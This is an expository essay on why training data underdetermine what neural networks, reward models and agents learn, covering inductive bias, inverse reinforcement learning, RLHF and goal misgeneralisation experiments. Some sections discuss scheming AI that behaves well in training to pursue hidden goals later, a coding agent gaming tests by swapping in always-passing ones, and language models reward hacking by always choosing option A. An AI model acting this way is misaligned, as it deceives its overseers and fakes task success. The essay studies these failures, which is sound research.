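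These results are compatible with a preference for simple functions. Such a preference makes some rules far more probable than others, but it may be too weak to keep a network on the exact rule when a slightly more complicated one fits the training strings better. The networks were also tiny, though Abudy and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in large language models. They cite studies in which such models added short numbers correctly but often failed on long ones. Most of those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody had tried the description-length penalty on transformers.

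### Equal scores, different rules

If many rules fit, two training runs can end with different ones. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, networks that differed only in their random starting parameters learned many different rules from the same 64 labels. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in practice and called it underspecification. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on held-out photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones.

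Testing on held-out photographs from the old source could not have revealed this, just as it could not distinguish Animal from Pasture. An engineer who used held-out scores to choose between two such networks would be choosing at random.

This effect is harder to measure in large pretrained models, because repeating D'Amour's experiment would mean training one from scratch many times with different starting values, which is very expensive. Results from small networks may also be a poor guide to large ones. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training procedure adds to the initial bias towards simplicity. If so, measurements of untrained networks will not detect those added biases.

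### Features that people cannot see

Photographs contain patterns that help predict their labels but that people do not notice. Researchers found these patterns through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which adding a faint pattern of pixels to a picture of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though people could see no change. A picture altered to make one network misclassify it often made other networks give the same wrong label. This was evidence against what most researchers had assumed at first, that the network had memorised quirks of its own training set.

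In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found out why invisible changes to a picture can make a network misread it. They altered pictures so that a network misread them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the labels look mistaken, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that really do go with cats. The researchers called these patterns non-robust features. When they instead removed these features from the training pictures, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Several groups tried to rebut the findings but replicated them.

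Buckner sees a form of Goodman's riddle here. "Looks like a cat" and "has the invisible pattern that goes with cats" largely agree on ordinary photographs, and people project the first to new cases. Quine traced such habits to evolution, but Buckner points out that this origin does not show that other predicates are unfit for prediction. Some birds, for example, see real colours in one another's plumage that people cannot see.

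The comparison with "grue" is imperfect because non-robust features improve predictions about photographs the network has never seen, whereas nobody has ever made a successful prediction by using "grue" where it disagrees with "green". Non-robust features are more like the grass in the photographs of cows, which is a useful clue until someone photographs a cow on a beach or deliberately changes the picture.

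Buckner also warns that a feature that predicts well may be an artefact, something introduced by the method of observation, rather than a property of the things in the picture. A lens flare is a reliable sign of a bright light, but it is not an object in the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one particular forest gave him visual migraines. He had them nowhere else in the country, so his symptoms predicted the forest perfectly without being part of it.

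Buckner suggests two tests for artefacts. One is whether quite different methods find the same feature, and the other is whether changing the feature changes anything else. The first is difficult to apply to neural networks, because networks that share most of their design might also share their artefacts. The second is better, although Buckner thinks it may be too strict for some sciences. He adds that whether something counts as an artefact can depend on what the investigator wants to know. But whether a feature is an artefact matters little to a person who labels photographs, because an invisible pattern may be a real property of cats' fur and still not be what the person meant by "cat".

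### Can one count the goals that fit?

Some writers have used the number of fitting rules to predict what goals advanced AI systems will have. They worry about scheming, in which a system has a goal its developers didn't intend and behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, sets out the argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave well until training is over. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

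Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100,000,000 pairs of inputs, counting small numbers such as 0007, and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 pairs, which leaves

$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}\approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

functions that fit. Only a vanishingly small share of them gets even half of the other sums right. If training picked one at random, the network would be right about one new sum in 20,000, but real networks do generalise on this task. The count also suggests that larger networks should do worse, because they can compute more bad functions, and in practice they usually do better.

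This is decisive against anyone who gives every fitting function the same probability. But Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think that training avoids them. Belrose and Pope answer that people could have said the same about memorisation, and would have been wrong. This reply is weaker, because the success of networks at addition shows that training favours some functions over others, but not whether the favoured ones include those of a schemer.

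Steven Byrnes, who commented on their essay, thinks they should have counted programs instead of functions. Suppose every program is $L$ bits long. If a function needs only $\ell$ bits, the other $L-\ell$ can be anything, so at least $2^{L-\ell}$ programs compute it. Its share of all programs is then at least $2^{-\ell}$, which is Solomonoff's weight. A function that needs 10 bits has about a thousand times as many programs as one that needs 20. Counting programs therefore favours simple functions and does not predict that networks only memorise.

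Byrnes thinks a version of Carlsmith's argument survives, because a system might have many more goals than the ones we would like, and if a capable schemer does well in training whatever its goal is, training doesn't narrow them down. Another commenter asked what counting the goals adds once they are weighted by simplicity. Counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance of winning. But if a bent coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though most possible values are not.

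The objection seems right, so the dispute is now about what training tends to produce. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts at least slightly against schemers. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody cannot support such a low number, because it only rebuts an argument for scheming and gives no evidence against scheming itself. The figure has to rest on their claims about what networks tend to learn, which they present only briefly.

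### What a count can show

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to explain the difficulty. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If someone draws a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle), how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
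- If we choose a random radius and then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4.

Each method gives equal weight to every possibility, but the methods count different sets of possibilities. The question has no answer until we specify how the chord is drawn. Likewise, the share of bad outcomes among trained systems may depend on whether we count functions, programs, goals or parameter settings.

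One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting that didn't have a preference for them built in. The author replied that this is itself a counting argument, applied to ways of counting. He added that very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how hard it would be to make training favour friendly goals.

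To turn a count into a probability, one needs a measure, which here means a number $\mu(f)$ for how likely training is to produce each rule $f$. If $F$ is the set of fitting rules and $B$ contains the bad ones among them, the probability of a bad rule, given that training ends with one that fits, is

$$\frac{\sum_{f\in B}\mu(f)}{\sum_{f\in F}\mu(f)}.$$

Counting the members of $B$ and $F$ gives this number only if $\mu$ is the same for all of them. The experiments on addition and on seven-bit inputs show that $\mu$ varies from member to member.

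Counting the rules that fit the labels can show that the labels leave a new case open, even without a measure. The count also limits what training can do. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so no training procedure can give more than ten rules a probability of 10% or higher. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, $2^{64}$ rules still fit after 64 labels, so nearly all of them must be extremely improbable, whichever rules the network tends to learn. Singling out one of them takes another 64 bits of information, which must come from the network's design, its training procedure and its random starting point. We cannot tell from the count which rule the network will learn.

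## When different reward functions fit the same behaviour

An engineer who cannot write down a reward function for good driving may still be able to infer one from a good driver's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from a policy or a record of what somebody did. A program trained only to copy the driver is little help on roads she never drove, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions researchers who have used inferred rewards to guide self-driving vehicles in new environments. Much of the method's appeal therefore depends on whether the inferred reward function correctly scores behaviour in novel cases.

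Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and pays $R(s,a,s')$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts for only $\gamma^t$ as much, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The return of a whole course of events is

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that an expert's policy is optimal and characterised all the reward functions that would make it so. There are always many. For example, if every transition gives the same constant reward $c$, every policy has a return of $c/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal. A reward of 0 for everything therefore fits a driver who keeps to her lane as well as one who drives off the road. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function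 under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out constant rewards, but the driver's behaviour is no evidence that her preferences are as strong as they could be.

Many later methods assume that the expert makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. In one standard model, the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking $a$ and then acting optimally, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the expert is. Under a constant reward, this model predicts that the driver will brake, accelerate and swerve equally often. Briefly observing the driver would rule that out, but many other reward functions would still fit.

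### Potential shaping

Some of these differ only in when they pay. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, or potential, to each state, and define a new reward function

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This change is potential shaping. Over a whole course of events, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0),$$

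because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything that can happen from $s_0$ loses the same amount, so whichever policy was best is still best.

For example, a robot might start in a hall with two doors, the left leading to the kitchen and the right to the garden. From either room it can step into the street, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$, and the potential is 10 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else.

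| Route | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, original reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Garden, original reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen, shaped reward | 9 | −9 | 0.9 |
| Garden, shaped reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The two reward functions rank the doors the same way because their returns are the same, even though the shaped one gives a large reward for the step into the kitchen and a large penalty for the step out. Noisy choices can't be used to tell the two functions apart either. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that these choices depend only on how the values of the actions available in a state compare with one another, and shaping changes all those values by the same amount.

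In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does too. They also proved that any other change can lead to a worse policy without further assumptions about the environment.

Shaping cancels out wherever the doors lead, so it stays harmless if somebody rebuilds the house, provided the rewards are attached to transitions. Many methods use simpler reward functions of the form $R(s,a)$, which give the 9 points for taking the left door rather than for arriving in the kitchen. If builders then swap the two rooms, going left returns $9+0.9\times1=9.9$ and going right returns $0.9\times(-9)=-8.1$, even though the doors are still equally good under the original rewards.

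### Outcomes that never occurred in training

Other differences between reward functions also don't show up in training but can matter a great deal afterwards. Suppose an agent can either wait, for a reward of 0, or push. In training, pushing always leads to outcome 1, which has a reward of 1. Reward function A assigns −10 to outcome 2, and reward function B assigns it +10. Outcome 2 never occurs in training, but later it follows half of all pushes.

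| | Waiting | Pushing in training | Pushing later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 1 | $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-10)=-4.5$ |
| Reward B | 0 | 1 | $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(10)=5.5$ |

Pushing is the best action in training under both reward functions, so an expert who followed either would behave the same way there. Later, waiting is best under A, while pushing is still best under B. An agent that had learned B when A was correct would lose 4.5 on average with every push.

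The number 10 is arbitrary. If outcome 2 has value $v$, pushing is later worth $(1+v)/2$, so setting $v=2L-1$ makes pushing worth any number $L$ without changing anything in training. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever the probabilities of the outcomes change, one can choose any expected immediate reward for each action, and some reward function will give those rewards and still fit the training behaviour.

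The ambiguity would remain even if outcome 2 had occurred occasionally in training. If it followed a tenth of the pushes, and the average reward for pushing was 1, the rewards for outcomes 1 and 2 could be 1 and 1, 0 and 10, or 3 and −17. When the outcomes become equally likely, the average reward for pushing is 1, 5 or −7, respectively. The expert's choices depend only on the average, so we cannot infer from them how the reward differs between outcomes. Assuming that the reward depends only on the action would remove the ambiguity, but the learner's conclusion that pushing is worth 1 whatever happens next would be just as much of a guess.

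Skalse and colleagues classify sources of data by which changes to a reward function would leave the data unchanged. They assume unlimited data, so collecting more of the same kind would not help distinguish the original reward function from the changed ones.

| Data | Changes that leave the data as they were |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
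| Noisy choices in every state | Potential shaping, and redistribution between outcomes that preserves the average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and any change to transitions the agent cannot reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any possible stretch of events | Any change to impossible transitions |

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on the use. For finding the best policy in the environment that produced the data, all four sources are good enough. For the push agent, none of them is, because outcome 2 was impossible in training. (Oddly, noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones. A judge who always picks the better of two options gives us only their order, but one who errs more often when they are close also gives us an idea of the distance between them.)

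The obvious remedy is to watch the expert in several environments. Suppose outcome 2 gradually becomes more common, and the expert switches from pushing to waiting when its probability passes 1/11. Then outcome 2 must be worth −10 to her, since $\tfrac{10}{11}(1)+\tfrac1{11}(-10)=0$. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments will transfer, even if those environments do not completely identify the reward. This seems the right approach where it is feasible, but it requires someone willing to produce outcome 2. It also assumes that the expert knows the odds and acts sensibly on them.

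### Separating a goal from the way of pursuing it

If the expert keeps pushing at even odds, she may like outcome 2 or she may be bad at probability. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proved that no amount of behaviour can settle which. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

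Even if we know a person's whole policy $\pi$, including what they would do in situations that never arise, every reward function still fits it. This is because there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$.

Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function does not reliably exclude such a planner. For example, a chess player may want to win but sometimes leave her queen undefended. Her moves also fit someone who wants nothing and just makes those moves, or someone whose only wish in each position is to make the move she makes. Mindermann and Armstrong show that pairs like the last two are nearly as simple as any pair that fits can be. Every pair that fits has to produce $\pi$, and a few extra instructions turn $\pi$ into one of those two kinds of pair.

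They also describe a pair with the opposite goal. Write $-p$ for the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

On this description, the chess player wants to lose, and she is as bad at losing as we took her to be good at winning. This description adds only two minus signs, so it is about as complex as the original, but an assistant that accepted it would help her lose.

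Simplicity depends on the programming language here too, so Mindermann and Armstrong restrict the claim to languages in which operations like negation are short. They also conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

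Critics have focused on the conjecture. They argue that a description of someone's goals and biases is long, but so is a description of everything she would do, and the shortest way to specify her moves may be to specify what she wants and how she thinks. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that description, making them slightly longer than the right pair. Armstrong answers that the right pair also contains information about how far each move falls short of the best one, and that nobody has found a simple way to calculate this from the moves. That is some evidence for the conjecture, though a simple method could exist without anyone having found it.

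Another objection is that the argument would also discredit the use of simplicity in physics. One can describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that happens, and this doesn't trouble physicists. But physicists mostly want predictions, and a law with two minus signs that cancel predicts as well as the original. The assistant discards the chess player's planner and keeps only $R$, so the signs no longer cancel. The pair with the opposite goal therefore seems to be the strongest part of the argument. A strict rule of choosing the shortest description might still get the sign right by a few bits, but relying on that would be reckless.

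A better reply is that the player groans and says "I didn't see the bishop". This is good evidence that she wanted to win, if we assume she means it. But her groan and her words are also behaviour, and someone who wanted to lose and reliably did the opposite of what she wanted might groan too. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we need to add normative assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them. Spectators mostly agree that she blundered, so people evidently share many of these assumptions already. As with Smith, who forgets to carry, we need a standard of correctness before we can call anything an error.

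### Scores from human comparisons

Language models present the same difficulties in a different form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Engineers train a network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

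$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

If raters choose the first of two answers three times out of four, its score must be $\ln 3\approx1.1$ higher than the second's. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit those choices, and so do 101.1 and 100. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt does not change which answer to a prompt scores highest, so this ambiguity is usually as harmless as potential shaping.

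This ambiguity matters more when the comparisons fall into separate groups. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items linked by a chain of similar comparisons. Suppose raters compare poems with poems and computer programs with computer programs. Adding 50 to the score of every poem changes none of the predicted choices. If a user then asks for something to cheer up a programmer, the answer could be a poem or a program, and the raters' choices don't show which should score higher. Which one does score higher depends on the network's inductive bias.

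Even within a connected group, predictions for pairs that nobody has compared rest on the model's assumptions. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C equally often, the scores imply that A would beat C nine times out of ten, but people may prefer C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that preferences can run in a circle when different qualities decide different comparisons, and no set of scores can represent such preferences.

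Pooling the choices of different people loses information too. Suppose half the raters rank three jokes X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. The raters then split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly if each of the six possible rankings is held by a sixth of them. Bradley–Terry gives the three jokes equal scores in both cases, but Y is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of a third of the raters in the second. Asking each person to rank all three jokes would reveal the difference.

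Raters may also not be paying attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a model in which, if a share $q$ of raters choose the first answer,

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\beta(v_1-v_2)+\eta.$$

The values of the two answers are $v_1$ and $v_2$, and $\beta\ge0$ is how closely the raters attend to the difference. The default $\eta$ is a leaning unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. For any values and any $\beta$, some $\eta$ makes the equation true. More raters would only make the estimate of $q$ more precise. A prior would produce an estimate of the values, but the comparisons could not correct it, just as green emeralds did not change the odds between green and grue. If raters have no defaults, their choices determine which answer is better, but not by how much.

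### What the rater believed

Raters can also be wrong about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was grasping the ball.

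Lang and Forré propose attributing the feedback to what the rater believed had happened. Suppose grasping is worth $g$ to the rater and hovering in front of the ball is worth $h$. If the rater thinks that every video shows a grasp, the feedback is always $g$. A learner that ignores this belief would assign $g$ to hovering as well. A learner given the rater's beliefs avoids that mistake, but any value of $h$ still fits the feedback, because the rater never believed that the hand was hovering.

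They analyse the remaining ambiguity in general terms. Let $r$ be the vector of values the rater attaches to features like these, $E$ the matrix of features the rater believes are present in each observation, and $\Lambda$ the matrix of features actually present in each course of events. The feedback is $Er$ and the true returns are $\Lambda r$. Two value vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$ fit the same feedback if $E(r_1-r_2)=0$, and the difference is harmless if $\Lambda(r_1-r_2)=0$ too. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to cover every combination of features that can occur. A second camera at the side would remove the ambiguity in this example, because the rater would sometimes see the hand hovering and rate it accordingly.

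This assumes that the engineers know what the rater believes. If they don't, positive feedback on a hovering hand might come from someone who was fooled and likes grasping, or from someone who saw correctly and likes hovering. Lang and Forré relax the assumption by allowing a more flexible model of the rater that can represent everything the true one can. This works if the observations also remove the flexible model's ambiguity, which is presumably harder the more flexible the model is. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but have not tested the idea.

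### Low error with high regret

A reward model can be accurate on nearly all of its data and still lead to a terrible policy, because training an agent on its scores changes which cases occur. Suppose the earlier example had a third action, shoving, which always leads to outcome 2. The true value of outcome 2 is −10, but the reward model gives it +10. If one case in 10,000 in the data is a shove, and the model is right about everything else, its average error is $20/10{,}000=0.002$. Its error on held-out cases from the same source would be about the same. An agent trained on the model's scores will shove every time and get −10, when it could have got 1 by pushing. The agent's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy, is 11.

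Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low enough average error guarantees low regret for a given source of data, but that no single threshold works for every source. In the example, shoving can look at least as good as pushing only if the model's errors about the two add up to at least 11. If one case in 10,000 is a shove, an average error below 0.0011 rules this out. If only one in a million is a shove, the average error must be below 0.000011. If the data contain no shoves, the average error can be 0 and the regret can still be 11. Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when training penalises the agent for straying from its initial policy, as is common with language models.

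## What agents pursue when two goals earned the same reward

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the reward function is correct in every situation, including those that never arise in training. If two goals call for the same actions in every training episode, the agent earns the same rewards for pursuing either one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent then meets a new situation and competently pursues the unintended goal.

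*Reward Function Design* distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, where the reward function gives points for unwanted behaviour. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might replace them with tests that always pass. Engineers can fix specification gaming by changing the reward function, but in goal misgeneralisation the reward function has no mistake to fix.

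Many agents choose their actions with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, so even a correct reward function does not determine what they do in a new situation. Training makes the estimate roughly accurate in the situations the agent visits. Elsewhere the estimate may be wrong, but the agent still acts on it and receives any reward only afterwards. *Reward Function Design* gives the example that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, although their brain's reward system would score the experience highly.

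### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same rewards. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

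An agent can pick up a coin by accident, so its success rate is a poor guide to its goal. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for an agent that moved and jumped rightwards at random.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. If an agent that ignores coins still hits about 55% of the moved ones, it would lose less than 1% of the available reward, but this was enough to change what agents learned. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner.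 Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before agents stopped using the corner as a guide.

The CoinRun agent's exact goal is hard to identify. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent's value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value function matches the goal "reach the wall", while the policy matches "move right", and both goals fit the training levels.

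The definition of goal misgeneralisation must also distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from plain failure. Langosco and colleagues compare how well the agent's path $\tau$ is predicted by assuming that it is pursuing some reward function and by assuming that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. Misgeneralisation requires low reward and $p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$ on average. On a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed under this test, while one that got stuck when it started somewhere new had a probability of 0.07. The calculation becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers judged those cases by watching the agent.

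### Mazes with coloured shapes

These experiments show that an agent can pursue an unintended goal, but not how to predict which goal it will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make this prediction from an agent's training history. Their agents move through mazes of 8 by 8 squares, which they see as small colour images. Each training maze contains a goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earns 1 point and ends the episode, and every other step subtracts 0.1.

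The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a different red or black goal. This gave 96 agents trained in two stages, or 108 agents including the 12 originals.

They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes per pair and recording which object it reached first, if either. The tests added the colour green and two new shapes, making 24 kinds of object and 276 pairs.

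None of the 108 agents had ever encountered two objects at once, so their rewards did not determine which object they would choose from any of these pairs. An agent trained on red crosses earns full reward whether it pursues crosses, red things or any object it can find. Nobody had decided whether such an agent ought to prefer a blue cross or a red ring, just as Karl had never decided whether *Mensch* covers a man-hawk. The experiment can therefore show what training produces, but not whether the result is right.

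To check whether the agents chose haphazardly, Brown and Young used the Bradley–Terry model to give each object a score, with an agent in place of the human raters. No such scores would fit circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions had an average directional accuracy of 89.73%. The average covers 298 agents, including 190 more from training runs that added distractors, which are objects worth nothing.

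The agents' choices were therefore quite coherent, although their training had not required this. This kind of coherence is modest, since a moth that always flew to the brighter of two lamps would show it too.

### What the maze agents preferred

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only slightly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in their mazes. When they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

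Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that had learned to pursue another red object before training on red crosses came to value crosses much less than an agent that started with red crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

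The order of training mattered for the same reason. Swapping the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably when two goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters.

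1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape.
2. Give the simulated agent ten adjustable numbers $w$, and let the value of an object be $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents. It controls how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
3. Let the simulated agent reach a lone object with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$, and adjust $w$ in small steps that increase the reward from the training goal.
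4. If there is a second stage, start it with the $w$ that the first stage produced.
5. In a test with objects A and B, make the probabilities of reaching A, B and neither proportional to $e^{v_A}$, $e^{v_B}$ and 1.

The simulation includes a term, weighted by a constant $\tau$, that stops the goal's value from rising for ever. Without distractors, a stage that runs to completion changes $w$ to

$$w'=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^T\phi\rVert^2}\,S^T\phi.$$

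The numerator is the amount by which the goal's value falls short of its target, $1/\tau$. Training makes up the shortfall and then stops.

To see why order matters, consider a simplified case in which all features gain value equally fast and do not affect one another, every value starts at 0, and the target is 2.

| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "ring" | Value of "cross" |
|---|---|---|---|
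| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the middle row, the red ring first gets a value of 2, split evenly between its features. A red cross is then worth 1 because it is red, so the second stage adds only 1 more, again split evenly. The agent ends up valuing rings more than crosses, even though its most recent rewards were all for crosses. If the first goal had been a blue ring, the red cross would have started from 0 and the order would have made no difference.

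The features don't actually gain value equally. With the $S$ that Brown and Young fitted to their data, training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to "cross" as to "red", while training on a red diamond adds about a quarter more to "red" than to "diamond".

All 298 agents share the method's 57 fitted constants. Brown and Young compared the method with simpler versions, using a loss that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, where 0 is perfect. They also fitted the constants to agents with one stage of training and used them to predict the behaviour of agents with two.

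| Method | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but with all stages at once | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but with the last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting separate scores to each agent's own choices gives a loss of 0.092, the lowest that any method relying on such scores can achieve. Latent policy gradients closes almost four fifths of the gap between the loss from predicting equal chances and this minimum. It also correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 87.71% of the pairs that were not near-ties, or 79.03% excluding episodes where the agent reached neither object. These results come from the same data used to set the method's constants, but holding out a quarter of the training histories raised the loss only slightly,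 to 0.153.

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so an agent's last goal is a poor predictor of what it will pursue. Ignoring the order of the stages makes them only slightly worse. Order affects preferences but accounts for little of their overall variation.

### When the correct answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) set up a similar ambiguity for language models. They turned school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and prepared two versions of the same 1,266 training questions. One version shuffled the options, and the other always put the correct answer at A. They used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, rewarding them for choosing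 the correct option and for using the right format. In the always-A version, the rewarded answers were all correct, but a model could earn every reward without doing any maths by always choosing A in the right format.

The models answered 135 new questions with shuffled options. Qwen2.5 1.5B got about 67% right after training on questions whose options were also shuffled. After training on questions where the correct answer was always A, it chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would score. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

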